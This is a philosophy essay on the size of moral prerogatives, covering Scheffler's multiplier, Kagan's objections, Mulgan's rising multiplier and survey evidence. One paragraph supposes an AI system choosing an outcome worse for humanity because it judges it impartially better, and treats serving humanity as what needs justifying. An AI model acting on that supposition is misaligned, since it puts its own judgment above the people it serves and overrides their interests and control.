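# How Large Moral Prerogatives Are: Multipliers, Cost Limits and Dual Rankings

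## What a moral prerogative is and how its size can be measured

A moral prerogative is a permission to do less than the impartially best act because of what the person choosing would have to give up to do the best act. Suppose a woman can save either her own life or the lives of two strangers, and nobody else can save any of them. If everyone's good counts equally, two deaths are worse than one, but most people think she may save herself. If they are right, she has a prerogative, and it must have some size. Perhaps she may not save herself rather than two thousand strangers, or let two strangers die to spare herself a broken arm. Philosophers have proposed several rules for determining that size, and the rules give very different results.

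Samuel Scheffler coined the full term, "agent-centred prerogative", in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). The agent is whoever has to act. Other philosophers call these prerogatives agent-relative permissions, or options.

### Consequentialism and the objection that it demands too much

A prerogative is a departure from consequentialism, the view that the right act is always the one with the best outcome, impartially judged. As Scheffler describes it, consequentialism first ranks outcomes from best to worst, and the ranking is the same whoever is choosing. It then requires the agent, in every case, to bring about the highest-ranked outcome open to her. Consequentialists all accept this requirement but disagree about the ranking. Classical utilitarians rank outcomes by total satisfaction, while others also care about how the good is spread among people. Most consequentialists state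 the requirement in terms of expected value to allow for uncertainty, but the cases are easier to follow if the agent knows what will happen.

A person can accept the ranking but reject the requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists eleven claims within classical utilitarianism. One, agent-neutrality, is that an outcome's value is the same whether or not it is judged from the agent's own position. Another, the maximising claim, is that rightness depends only on which outcome is best. A defender of prerogatives can keep agent-neutrality and drop the maximising claim. The woman in the example can agree that two deaths are worse than one, even if the one is her own, but deny that she must therefore die.

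Consequentialism leaves her no such choice. Thomas Hurka's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2024) applies the same reasoning to everyday choices. On this view, spending an evening watching television is wrong if volunteering at a food bank would do more good, and volunteering there is wrong if delivering medical aid in Africa would do even more. A well-off person must keep giving to famine relief as long as each gift helps others more than it hurts him, possibly until he is as badly off as they are. Because the best act is always a duty, no act is admirable but optional.

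The demandingness objection is that nobody can reasonably owe this much. Critics often conflate it with a separate objection, that consequentialism permits too much because it can allow or even require killing one innocent person to save two. W. D. Ross, whose main work on ethics appeared in 1930, recognised independent duties not to kill, lie or break promises, so his theory avoids the objection about killing. But he held that people must do the most good they can when none of those duties applies, so his theory also requires the woman to die for the two strangers. A small concession does not answer the demandingness objection, because a theory that lets her refuse to die for two strangers but requires her to die for three will still strike many people as too harsh.

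Consequentialists can reply, as Henry Sidgwick did, that people know their own needs better than those of distant strangers, so looking after oneself and one's family often does the most good. That may be true, but nobody needs special knowledge to see that two lives outweigh one, or that $1,000 does more for starving people than for a comfortable donor's household. Scheffler also points out that advice to look after oneself is not a prerogative if it rests entirely on the good that doing so produces, because it no longer applies when another policy would do more good.

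A bolder reply is to accept consequentialism's demands and reject the intuition that they are excessive. Shelly Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), examined three defences of the permission to do less than the best, found all of them inadequate, and raised the possibility that the intuition is mistaken. Peter Singer argued instead from a case on which people agree. Anyone who can pull a drowning child out of a pond must do so, even if it dirties their clothes, and Singer saw no relevant difference between this rescue and famine relief. Hurka observes that the pond case can support a duty to make large donations but cannot establish consequentialism. For that, Singer would need people to agree that a rescuer must give up both legs to save the child, or her life to save two children, and there is no such agreement.

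Sobel (2007), in *The impotence of the demandingness objection*, criticized how the objection counts costs. If the woman must die for the two strangers, her death counts as a cost of the requirement. If she may save herself, the strangers' deaths do not count as a cost of the permission, although each of them loses as much as she would. Sobel argued that anyone who counts costs this way has already rejected consequentialism and so cannot use the objection as a reason to reject it. Hurka replies that a duty is demanding on the person who has it, so only effects on her count. This explains why the objection leaves out the strangers' losses, but it will not persuade someone who weighs everyone's losses equally, and to that extent Sobel is right. The question of how large a prerogative is arises only for those who already grant that a cost to the agent has some special standing.

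### Requirements, permissions and restrictions

An act is required if it would be wrong not to do it, and permissible if it is not wrong to do it. In 1958 J. O. Urmson argued that the traditional sorting of acts into obligatory, indifferent and prohibited left out an important class, which includes a soldier's throwing himself on a live grenade to save others. Philosophers now call such acts supererogatory, meaning that they are morally better than some permissible alternative but not required. David Heyd reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) that philosophers disagree about whether a supererogatory act must cost the agent anything, because small favours can go beyond duty at almost no cost. A prerogative always involves a cost, because the cost of the best act is what makes a lesser act permissible and the best act supererogatory. If the woman may save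 herself, she does more than her duty when she saves the strangers.

A prerogative permits but never forbids, so someone who may refuse to die for strangers may still choose to die for them. Scheffler insists on this, and adds that a person whose chief project in life is to bring about the best outcomes remains free to do so. A parent who can save either his own child or two strangers has a prerogative if he is permitted, but not required, to save his child. If he must save his child, and would do wrong by saving the strangers, he has a special duty to the child instead.

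Many moral theories sometimes forbid doing the best act, and Scheffler calls these bans restrictions. In his schematic case, an agent can harm one innocent person or refrain, knowing that if she refrains, five other people will each harm a different innocent person in the same way. Those who think she must still refrain accept a restriction. Unlike a restriction, a prerogative leaves the agent permitted to do the best act and removes only the duty to do it. Common-sense morality contains both, but Scheffler's own proposal, which he calls a hybrid theory, contains a prerogative and no restrictions.

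### Cost to the agent and loss to others

To compare rules, let P be the act the agent prefers and A the impartially best alternative. Let c be what the agent loses by doing A instead of P, and let L be what everyone else loses, on balance, if she does P instead of A. Switching from P to A changes total well-being by L − c, so A is the better act exactly when L is greater than c. In the case of the woman and the two strangers, c is one life and L is two, so the outcome is one life worse if she saves herself.

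The size of a prerogative is the largest L that the agent may allow to avoid a given c. A rule may set different limits depending on c, such as one for avoiding a headache, another for saving the agent's leg and another for saving the agent's life.

Consequentialism requires that L ≤ c, so the agent may do what she prefers only if others lose no more by it than she gains. She has a prerogative when L may be larger than c. Egoism is the extreme case and sets no limit on L, but it also forbids some sacrifices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines ethical egoism as the view that an agent ought to produce the outcome that is best for herself, and an egoist of that kind would call the woman's sacrifice wrong. Some libertarians, who recognise duties not to harm but no duty to help, also set no limit on the help a person may withhold, but they leave the sacrifice optional.

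The range between the extremes is wide. The table gives the largest permissible L under four rules, for an agent who stands to lose nothing, one unit of well-being or ten. The two middle rules let her weigh her own losses more heavily than other people's by a fixed factor, as Scheffler proposed.

| Rule | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Up to 2 times the cost | 0 | 2 | 20 |
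| Up to 100 times the cost | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No limit | any L | any L | any L |

With a factor of 2, the woman may save herself rather than two strangers, but she must die to save three. With a factor of 100, she need not die to save fewer than 101. Both rules grant a prerogative, but Hurka says the first is still very demanding. So knowing that someone believes in prerogatives tells us little about how much she thinks people owe others.

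Both c and L stand for well-being, and money is a poor proxy for it. A gift of $1,000 is a small c for a rich household and a large one for a poor household. The same sum can even be a different c for the same person, because people generally mind giving up what they have more than going without what they never had. The measure also assumes that one person's loss can be compared with another's, and philosophers still disagree about how to do this. Scheffler himself calls the appearance of mathematical precision "wholly artificial". The numbers are still useful because they show differences between rules that vaguer talk of reasonable sacrifice would hide.

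Only losses to the agent, or on some views also to people close to her, count towards c. A bystander who can save either the woman or the two strangers has no c to weigh against L, so he must save the two.

Some ways of making morality less demanding have no size in this sense, because they do not depend on c. Liam Murphy proposed that each person need do only what would be her share if everyone else did theirs. Suppose two people could together save a life for $20, and one of them refuses to pay his $10. On Murphy's principle, the other has no duty to pay the full $20, even though the cost is trivial. But if two strangers are drowning and only one person can help, the principle still allows morality to require her to die saving them. The principle is too lax when c is tiny and too strict when c is enormous, which is a good reason to make the rule depend on c.

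### What a good rule should deliver

When helping costs the agent nothing, she must help, so the largest permissible L at c = 0 should be 0. Kagan takes it as obvious that a person who can save a life at no cost to herself has to do so, and only an egoist or a strict libertarian is likely to disagree. The limit should also stay low when the cost is slight. Otherwise, an agent would be permitted to let a child drown in a pond to keep her trousers clean.

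Restrictions aside, the best act must always be permissible. This is hard to explain, as Kagan showed with two of the defences he examined. Thomas Nagel held that an agent's reasons to pursue her own projects can outweigh her reasons to promote the general good. If they do, it is unclear why she may act against the weightier reasons and sacrifice her projects. Heyd held that the two kinds of reasons cannot be compared in strength. That would explain why she may choose either way, but it would also let her refuse when the sacrifice is negligible. A successful rule must allow her to make a large sacrifice for the general good while still requiring a small one.

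Small changes in L should not abolish the choice. Hurka argues that if an agent may choose between one unit of good for herself and ten for others, she should often still have a choice when the ten becomes nine or eleven. A view that simply weighs reasons against each other fails this test. Suppose the agent's reason to benefit herself is exactly ten times as strong, unit for unit, as her reason to benefit others, and she must follow the stronger reason. At ten she may do either. At eleven she must help the others, and at nine she must help herself, which makes the best act wrong. A permission with a limit of ten does better because it leaves her free to choose at every L between one and ten. She still loses the choice at eleven, but any exact limit has a cutoff somewhere. A view fails the test if it allows a choice only at the cutoff.

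Finally, a very large L should be able to override an agent's projects. Scheffler notes that on virtually any moral view these projects become dispensable if things get bad enough from the impersonal standpoint, and that views differ over how bad things have to get. A person may finish her novel while strangers go without small comforts, but not when she alone could save a burning city. Philosophers dispute whether this holds for every cost. Scheffler leaves open whether some sacrifices are so great that no stakes could make them obligatory, and Hurka suggests death by torture as a possible example. For ordinary costs, at least, a rule with no upper limit on L is hard to distinguish from egoism.

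The same measure applies to an AI system that can either serve humanity or bring about an outcome that is worse for humanity but better when every being's good counts equally. Let c be humanity's loss if the AI brings about the better outcome, and L everyone else's loss if it serves humanity instead. Each rule for the size of a prerogative then determines how much worse the outcome may be before the AI acts wrongly in favouring humanity, but only if an agent may use a prerogative to spare someone other than itself.

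## Scheffler's multiplier on the agent's own interests

Before Scheffler proposed his fixed multiplier in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, he considered and rejected a cruder idea.

### The protected zone

Scheffler first asked whether a prerogative could work like an allowance of free time. For half of her time, say, an agent would have to produce the best outcomes she could, and for the other half she could do anything. He called this a protected zone. He admitted that the idea might seem too ludicrous to discuss, but thought it was worth seeing where it went wrong.

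One fault is that the verdicts depend on when an emergency happens and not on what the agent and the strangers stand to lose (c and L). During her hours on duty the agent has no prerogative, so the woman who can save either herself or two strangers must save the strangers and die. During her free hours there is no limit on L, so she may let two thousand strangers drown to avoid leaving the cinema.

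Scheffler himself thought the protected zone was too weak because it splits each person into "a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist", whereas he thought the purpose of a prerogative was to let people live by their own values as one consistent character. He also thought it was too strong because it lifts every moral restraint for half of a person's life, so someone whose deepest wish is to hurt people could spend that half doing so. He concluded that an acceptable prerogative must let an agent's values shape her whole life and must restrict which values and acts it protects.

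A multiplier meets the first condition, because it applies to every choice the agent makes, but it is doubtful whether it meets the second. A sadist gets the same multiplier as a pianist because, as Kagan pointed out in a footnote, a multiplier restricts only how much others may lose, not which projects the agent may pursue.

### Three statements of the rule

In the 1982 text, Scheffler first allows each agent to weigh her own interests more heavily than other people's by a certain proportion. She may then bring about an outcome that is less than the best, so long as its inferiority to each better outcome does not exceed, "by more than the specified proportion", the sacrifice she would have to make to bring about the better one. If every outcome except the best fails this test, she must bring about the best.

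Kagan called the passage "rather garbled". Taken literally, he wrote, it makes an act permissible when the difference between two obscure magnitudes is no greater than some proportion, and he could not see what that might mean. Suppose that an outcome is 30 units worse than the best, and that bringing about the best would leave the agent 5 units worse off. The difference is 25 units. But a proportion is a pure number, such as 10, so 25 units of well-being can't be greater or less than it. If we compare the numbers anyway, the verdict depends on the choice of unit. With a unit ten times larger, the difference becomes 2.5, and the act changes from impermissible to permissible.

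A more charitable reader could take Scheffler to be comparing ratios, so that the inferiority of the outcome may be up to ten times the sacrifice. This makes sense, but it gives slightly the wrong rule. The inferiority of an outcome is L − c, so if it may be as much as 10c, L may be as much as 11c. The problem is clearer with a factor of 1, which ought to mean that the agent gives her interests no extra weight, but would still allow her to let others lose up to twice what she gains.

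Kagan's repair compares others' losses directly with the agent's gain. The agent may magnify her own benefits and losses, "giving them up to M times their objective weight". She may then do what she prefers if L ≤ M × c, where L is what others lose and c is what she gains. When M is 1, the rule is the same as consequentialism. Kagan added that M must be finite for the rule to differ from egoism.

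Scheffler adopted the same notation in "Prerogatives Without Restrictions", a 1992 essay that he revised for the later edition of the book. The agent may do P, the act she prefers, unless some alternative A has a better outcome, impartially judged, and the total net loss to others if she does P rather than A is more than M times her own net loss if she does A rather than P. This is Kagan's rule, stated to make clear that, as in the 1982 version, P must pass the test against every better alternative, not only the best.

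Scheffler called his original proposal "a very rough gesture" at the shape of a prerogative. He defended it by arguing that common-sense morality already seems to contain rough weightings of this sort, and that it is hard to see how any acceptable alternative to consequentialism could do without them.

### What the rule permits when M is 10

Scheffler never gave M a value. Hurka uses ten, a convenient number, to illustrate the view in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. If M is ten, the woman may save herself rather than ten strangers, but must die to save eleven. The table applies the same test to smaller stakes, in units of well-being.

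| c | L | 10 × c | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | She must do A |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | She may do either |
| 2 | 25 | 20 | She must do A |
| 4 | 30 | 40 | She may do either |
| 4 | 50 | 40 | She must do A |

Although the cutoff is exact, when c is 2 she may choose either act for any L above 2 and up to 20. The width of this range is (M − 1) × c, so it grows with M and with what she stands to lose. A reader who doubts that morality draws a line at exactly ten can treat M as a vague number around ten, and nearly all of the range remains.

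The best act is always permissible, because only an impartially better alternative can rule an act out, and the best act has none. Kagan's phrase "up to" also makes ten the most the agent may multiply by, so she is free to multiply by one and help the others.

The rule depends on changes in the agent's well-being but not on its level. Someone who would fall from 100 units to 98 and someone who would fall from 12 to 10 both have a c of 2, so both may let others lose 20, although the second is far worse off. Scheffler dealt with the claims of the badly off in another part of his theory, the ranking of outcomes, rather than by giving worse-off agents a larger multiplier.

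The last two rows of the table double the figures in the two rows before them, and the verdicts stay the same. Scaling both figures equally never changes the verdict, because dividing both sides of the rule by c gives L/c ≤ M, so only the ratio matters. An agent who may let others suffer ten headaches to avoid one of her own may also let ten people die to avoid her own death, and if she must accept a headache to spare others eleven, she must accept death to save eleven people. Someone who accepts this rule cannot also hold that people should be quick to help when the sacrifice is small but have wide latitude when it is large.

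The same property affects recurring demands. Suppose that by giving to famine relief, a donor loses 1 unit and others gain 11. With M at 10, he must give. If this happens a hundred times, he loses 100 units and others gain 1,100, so the ratio is still 11. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that applying the rule to the whole series of gifts gives the same verdict as applying it to each one. So a fixed multiplier gives no relief to someone worn down by a long run of demands, each of which would be reasonable on its own.

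### A variant that Scheffler called more demanding

In a footnote to the 1982 passage, Scheffler described another way to use the extra weight. The agent would still give her own interests greater weight, but she would be permitted to produce only outcomes that rank at least as high as the highest-ranked outcome she could produce "consistently with" that weighting. He thought this version more demanding and less plausible than the one in his main text.

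On the natural reading of the proposal, the agent multiplies her own good by M and finds the outcome that then ranks highest. She may produce that outcome or any outcome above it in the impartial ranking. Suppose that M is 10 and she has three options, each written as her own good followed by the good of others.

| Option | Impartial value | Value with her own good multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
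| (10, 0) | 10 | 100 |
| (1, 20) | 21 | 30 |
| (2, 40) | 42 | 60 |

Under the main rule she may choose (10, 0). With the best option, (2, 40), she would lose 8 and others would gain 40. With (1, 20) she would lose 9 and others would gain 20. In both cases others would gain less than ten times what she would lose. She may also choose (2, 40), but not (1, 20), because (2, 40) is better for others by 20 and better for her by 1. Her c is therefore −1, and it stays negative whatever the multiplier.

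Under the variant, she starts from the option with the highest weighted value, (10, 0), which has an impartial value of 10. She may therefore produce any outcome with an impartial value of at least 10, and all three qualify. The variant permits (1, 20), even though both she and everyone else would do better under (2, 40). In this case the variant is the less demanding rule.

The result does not depend on these numbers. Let w be the option with the highest weighted value, and suppose that the main rule permits some option x that ranks below w impartially. Since w has a higher weighted value than x, others lose more than M times c if the agent does x instead of w. Since w is also impartially better, the main rule forbids x, which contradicts the supposition. So every option that the main rule permits ranks impartially at least as high as w, and the variant permits it too. The one exception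 is a tie for the highest weighted value, where the variant may exclude the tied option with the lower impartial rank. Ties aside, the two rules agree when there are only two options.

On this reading Scheffler was right that the variant is less plausible, but the reason is that it is too lax. His remark would be true on a different reading, where the agent must do at least as well as the best outcome that her extra weighting leaves permissible. But the weighting always leaves the best outcome permissible, so she would always have to produce it and would have no prerogative.

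### How large M could be

Scheffler left the value of M open, but opinions about cases narrow the range. Anyone who thinks an agent may do P is committed to an M of at least L/c, or below L/c if they think she must do A. For example, if the woman may save herself rather than two strangers but not rather than two thousand, M is at least 2 and less than 2,000. Cases in between would narrow the range further, but people's opinions about them are less firm and may not fit any single value of M.

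Kagan argued that opinions of this kind push M too high. Most people believe that they need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. Suppose that a person who dies loses 1,000 units and that $10,000 is worth 5 units to the donor. Then L/c is 200, and M must be at least 200 if he may keep his money. Suppose also that he could inherit $10,000 by killing his uncle. He would gain 5 units and his uncle would lose 1,000, so the ratio is again 200. Any M high enough to permit him to keep his savings therefore also permits the murder. If M is 199, the murder is wrong, but he must pay $10,000 to save the stranger.

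The difficulty arises because the rule depends on the size of the loss to others, not on who causes it. If an agent may allow a harm to avoid a certain cost, then, other things equal, she may inflict the same harm to avoid the same cost. Scheffler named this the symmetry condition. Moralities that forbid harming people for gain can rule out the murder separately, but his theory had no such restriction.

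Scheffler first replied that Kagan's example was poorly matched, because it compared killing one's uncle with letting a stranger die in some unspecified way. A matched pair would compare killing one's uncle for $10,000 with refusing to pay $10,000 to stop someone else from murdering him, and it is much less obvious that one may refuse. Scheffler did not rely on this objection, since he assumed that Kagan could find a matched pair that supported his argument.

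Scheffler's main reply was that Kagan had treated $10,000 as the same c in both cases, although paying out savings usually hurts more than forgoing an inheritance. Suppose that paying out $10,000 would make the man 5 units worse off, and forgoing the inheritance only 3. The ratios are then 200 and about 333, and any M between them lets him keep his savings but forbids the murder. The range becomes far wider when the other effects of murder on the killer are counted. Scheffler listed fear, shame, self-loathing, ostracism, prison and damage to the killer's ability to live a fulfilling life. If these come to 50 units, the murder leaves him 47 units worse off overall. He then sacrifices nothing by refraining, so no M, however large, permits the killing.

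The same reasoning answers a more general version of the worry, that an M large enough to excuse people from feeding the starving in distant countries would also let them send poisoned food there. Feeding the starving takes a great deal of a person's money and time, while not sending poison takes almost none. The sacrifices usually differ even where the harms are equal, so the symmetry condition permits much less harm than it first appears to.

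The theory still permits some of these killings. A man with no scruples, who is sure he won't be caught, may gain the full 5 units from killing his uncle and lose the full 5 by saving the stranger. His two ratios are then the same, and Scheffler conceded that the theory seems to "reward psychopathy", because only people with a conscience have to refrain. He also considered how the objection might extend to everyone else. Ordinary people may feel worse about killing than about letting die only because they have absorbed the belief that killing is worse in itself, which is a belief his theory does not support. If everybody came to accept the theory, the difference in feeling might fade, and the difference in c would fade with it.

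Scheffler answered that people's horror of killing may come before common-sense morality and explain its appeal. He added that some of the penalties are not psychological, and that a lack of qualms does not prove that killing is in the killer's interest. These points are reasonable for most murders, but whether the rule permits a murder still depends on facts about the murderer's life, which is strange.

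Scheffler's other reply was that the losses to others, L, are not really equal, because a world in which people routinely killed for profit would be catastrophically worse than one in which they routinely kept their money while strangers died. But, as he acknowledged, the rule applies to one act at a time, and no single murder has such consequences. He thought that applying the weighing to general practices instead might justify a ban on harming people when doing so would not produce the best results. He granted, though, that a fuller account would have to explain how to balance the agents' interests against everyone else's at the level of rules.

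Sobel judged that Scheffler had made interesting points but could not rebut Kagan's general criticism. A case where the agent's own life is at stake supports that judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that if a person may save herself rather than two others, and killing is no worse than letting die, she may also kill two others to save herself, which even consequentialism forbids. Guilt and punishment count for less here because killing saves her life. Suppose they would halve the value of the life she saved. She then loses half a life if she refrains from killing one innocent person, and he loses a whole life if she kills him, so his loss is twice hers. Any M that lets her save herself rather than two strangers is at least 2, so it also lets her kill him.

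Scheffler's last suggestion was to change the form of the prerogative. The agent could give her own interests extra weight only if she did not harm others in pursuit of less than the best outcome. The multiplier would then be 1 for harms she inflicts and M for harms she fails to prevent. He had held this view in his doctoral dissertation but gave it up because he thought any reason for it would also support full restrictions on harming. By 1992 he no longer found that objection conclusive. For example, prohibitions on harming are easier to teach, absorb and obey than requirements to prevent harm. This could be a reason to draw the line there without being a reason to forbid harms that produce the best outcome. He accepted that some readers would not yet find an adequate reason for the line.

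If the line holds, the uncle case no longer bears on M, and only cases of withheld help can determine its value. One such case, the $10,000 paid to save a stranger, still requires an M of at least 200 on the figures used here. The woman could then save herself and let 200 strangers die, which gives some support to Tim Mulgan's doubt that a single multiplier can work for every size of sacrifice.

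## Multipliers that grow with the sacrifice

Under a fixed multiplier, only the ratio of L to c matters, so a value that suits grave sacrifices is too lenient about trivial ones. If M is 20, a woman may keep her legs while twenty strangers lose theirs, and many people would accept that. But she may also let twenty strangers have a headache to avoid having one herself, which seems selfish. Lowering M to 5 fixes the headache case, but she must then lose her legs to save the legs of six other people. Several philosophers have concluded that M should be larger when the agent has more to lose.

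### Mulgan's objection to a fixed multiplier

Mulgan (1994), in *The Demands of Consequentialism*, reached this conclusion by a different argument. In his example, a woman called Affluent can pay for her children's music lessons or give the money to Oxfam. Each further dollar she gives does the same amount of good but is a greater sacrifice than the one before, because she gives up the least important things first. Under Scheffler's rule, she must keep giving until the sacrifice of giving the next dollar, multiplied by M, equals the good it would do. Mulgan assumes that she reaches this point after giving 10% of her income.

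Affluent then hears a rumour that Oxfam's effectiveness has changed. If each dollar now does ten times as much good, she must give until the next dollar would be ten times as great a sacrifice as it was at her old stopping point. She would have to give up an activity worth nine times as much to her, per dollar, as the music lessons. If each dollar does only a tenth as much good, she may spend money on things worth a ninth as much to her, per dollar, as the lessons. Until she checks the rumour, she has little idea how much she must give.

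Suppose that a dollar is worth twice as much to Affluent each time her spending halves. If she owes 10% of her income at Oxfam's normal effectiveness, she owes 91% when Oxfam is ten times as effective and nothing when it is a tenth as effective.

Mulgan accepts that Affluent's duty should vary with the good she can do, but not this much. In all three situations the good she forgoes by keeping her money is far greater than the sacrifice she avoids, and he thinks the exact ratio should matter less. This argument will not persuade someone who believes that Affluent should give nearly everything when each dollar saves ten times as many lives.

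Mulgan argues that a moral theory should give the right results for the right reasons, so the fixed multiplier should work not only in the world as it is but also in other plausible situations, such as one where a charity's efficiency changes. A defender of the fixed multiplier could instead let M rise in proportion to the good at stake, so that Affluent owes the same sacrifice in all three situations, but then she would owe no more to save the world than to spare one stranger a mild headache. The required sacrifice therefore has to grow with the stakes, but more slowly than they do.

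### The assumption he drops

Consequentialists usually assume that the wrongness of an act is directly proportional to the good it forgoes. Mulgan points out that they need only hold that forgoing more good is more wrong, not that forgoing twice as much is twice as wrong. Scheffler's rule similarly treats sacrifice as proportional, so it can require ten times the sacrifice when ten times as much good is at stake. Mulgan drops the proportionality but still holds that more good at stake can require a larger sacrifice. His later article *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) describes the idea as a non-proportional account of how values, costs and reasons are related.

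Under the resulting rule, each successive unit of cost to the agent may count for more than the one before. Mulgan illustrates this with a scale that multiplies the first ten units by two and every later unit by five. The agent in his example has three options.

| Option | Impartial value | Cost to her, compared with z | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 100 | 17 | 55 |
| y | 75 | 10 | 20 |
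| z | 50 | 0 | 0 |

She may do z rather than x, because the weighted cost of 55 is greater than the 50 units of value she forgoes. She may not do z rather than y, because the weighted cost is only 20 and she would forgo 25 units. No constant weight gives both verdicts, because it would have to be below 2.5 to require y and at least 2.9 to excuse her from x.

Mulgan compares the weighted cost with the total value forgone, which is L − c. If we compare it with L instead, as in the rule L ≤ M × c, his weights of 2 and 5 become 3 and 6. The agent may then let others lose up to 30 units to avoid a cost of 10, and up to 72 to avoid a cost of 17. Dividing these limits by the costs gives multipliers of 3 and about 4.2. The general rule is therefore L ≤ M(c) × c, where the multiplier M(c) rises with the sacrifice c. Under this rule, doubling both c and L can make a required sacrifice optional. It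 can also matter whether a large sacrifice comes all at once or in parts, which causes problems when an agent has several options.

Mulgan also considered keeping M constant and letting each further unit of good for others count for less. In a choice between two acts, this has the same effect as letting M rise with the agent's loss. If others' losses count only as their square root, for example, the rule √L ≤ M × c is equivalent to L ≤ M² × c², so the effective multiplier is M² × c, which rises with c. Judgements about what is permissible in such choices therefore can't show whether an agent's own losses gain weight or other people's losses lose weight as they grow. Mulgan thought the two versions differed over how wrong an act is, and suspected that the best theory would combine them, but for simplicity he used the version in which the agent's losses gain weight.

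### How fast the multiplier must rise

With a rising multiplier, Affluent still owes more when Oxfam becomes ten times as effective, but her loss from the last dollar she must give is less than ten times what it was before. Mulgan says a suitable curve could keep her duties similar in all three situations. The table shows what this would take, on the same assumption about the value of money, if her own losses count double at her old stopping point and Oxfam has become ten times as effective.

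| Weight at her new stopping point | Cost of the last dollar, compared with before | Share of income she must give |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (unchanged) | 10 times | 91% |
| 5 | 4 times | 78% |
| About 18 | 1.1 times | 20% |

If the multiplier rises from 2 to 5, she still owes more than three quarters of her income. For her to owe 20%, the multiplier must grow almost ninefold while her total sacrifice only about doubles. A multiplier that rises this steeply works almost like a fixed limit on what she can owe.

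The figures in Hurka's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry imply a multiplier that grows more slowly. A person might be allowed to avoid a headache only if the benefit to others is less than five times her loss, but to keep her legs or her life if it is less than twenty or thirty times her loss. The next table uses twenty for legs and thirty for life, ignores the exact cutoffs, and covers cases where each stranger would suffer the same loss as the agent.

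| What the agent would lose | Fixed M of 5 | Fixed M of 20 | Rising M |
|---|---|---|---|
| A headache | 5 strangers | 20 strangers | 5 strangers |
| Her legs | 5 strangers | 20 strangers | 20 strangers |
| Her life | 5 strangers | 20 strangers | 30 strangers |

On a graph with c on the horizontal axis and the largest permissible L on the vertical axis, a fixed multiplier is a straight line from the origin. The rising multiplier is a curve that also starts at the origin, so an agent who would lose nothing must still help. On this curve, L is about five times c for small costs, and it bends upwards until L is thirty times c at the loss of a life. If M became infinite at some cost, the curve would turn vertical there and no stakes could require that sacrifice.

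In Hurka's figures the multiplier grows only sixfold between a headache and death. That is enough to distinguish a headache from the loss of a leg, but not to give the result Mulgan wants for Affluent, whose sacrifices fall within a much narrower range.

Hurka credits Mulgan, Frances Kamm (2007) and Theron Pummer (2023) with the idea that larger costs carry greater relative weight. Pummer's version gives the agent a permission to promote her own good instead of magnifying her interests. This permission has its own weight and competes with her duty to help others. If its weight grows faster than the good it protects, the permission has the same effect as a rising multiplier.

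### Whether the rise has a justification

An argument that people have prerogatives need not show that the multiplier grows with the sacrifice. Kamm, as Hurka reports, argues that people who always had to do what best promotes the good would matter only as means to it, not as ends in themselves. This could explain why a woman may refuse to give up her legs for two strangers. But if her loss grows from a headache to her legs and the strangers' losses grow too, the argument gives no reason for the ratio between them to change.

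Fiona Woollard argues that our bodies, time and resources would not really be ours if we had to give them up whenever others would benefit slightly more from them. Her argument might support a higher multiplier for a person's body than for her money. But that multiplier would depend on the kind of loss, not its size, so it would apply even to a headache.

In the like-for-like cases, the strangers' loss grows by the same factor as the agent's. If the verdict still changes, something other than the size of the loss must explain it, so the rising multiplier does not double-count the fact that losing one's legs is already a far larger c than having a headache.

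Mulgan's main argument for abandoning proportionality is that a rising multiplier fits people's considered judgements better. He admits that, for any particular curve, Oxfam could become so effective that Affluent's duties again rose tenfold. He replies that a philosopher could then choose a different curve, and that if some pattern of duties is acceptable, some theory must match it. This is true, but no single verdict could then count against the general idea, because any set of limits, one for each size of sacrifice, can be written as M(c) × c. A fixed multiplier is easier to refute, since one judgement about headaches determines what the agent must do about legs. The rising version requires only that the multiplier never falls. Kagan would not accept even a perfect fit as a justification, because he thinks defenders of a permission must go beyond "mere intuition mongering" and find the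 reasons for it.

People's opinions may not fit even the claim that M never falls as the sacrifice grows. On the earlier figures, Kagan's donor would lose 5 units by paying $10,000 to spare a stranger a loss of 1,000 units. The donor may keep the money only if M(5) is at least 200, and M must then be at least 200 when the agent's own life is at stake. If M is only 30 for a life, it is at most 30 for the $10,000, so the donor may let others lose no more than 150 units and has to pay.

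Anyone who thinks that the donor may keep his money, but that the woman must die to save a hundred people, needs a multiplier that is lower for her sacrifice than for his. A defender of the rising curve could say that losing $10,000 is a loss of more than 5 units for the donor, but it would have to be at least 33, or about a thirtieth of a life. The defender could also hold, as Singer does, that most people are wrong about how much they owe to charity.

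A multiplier that grows with the sacrifice also does not rule out killing an uncle for an inheritance. Mulgan grants that a non-proportional prerogative may still need a separate ban on killing for personal gain.

### What people say in surveys

If the curve rests on intuitions, it matters what people's intuitions are. In *Overdemanding Consequentialism?*, Bruder and Tanyi (2014) gave each of 143 students and staff at a German university one of four stories about a good act that required a sacrifice. In one, an engineer could either build an orphanage in Africa that nobody else would build or take a job at home. The researchers increased the sacrifice by making the job very lucrative, the one the engineer had always dreamed of, or both. Participants then said which act they would do, which was the thing to do overall, and which morality demanded.

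As the good act required a greater sacrifice, more people favoured the selfish one. But even when the sacrifice was greatest, fewer than half thought the selfish act was the thing to do overall. The highest figure for any story was 63%, in one where the good act was giving away an inheritance that would have bought a childhood dream house and financial security in old age. Only about 28% favoured the selfish act at the greatest sacrifice and also denied that the good one was morally required.

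In a larger study, *Consequentialism and Its Demands*, Tanyi and Bruder surveyed 1,001 people, chosen to match the German adult population in gender, age and education. In one of its eight stories, the choice was whether to give a freezing homeless person a coat, either a €30 jacket of no special importance or a €180 favourite. The researchers dropped two stories in which hardly anyone favoured the selfish act, which if anything raised the average. At the highest cost, just under 55% favoured the selfish act overall, and under 29% also denied that morality demanded the good one.

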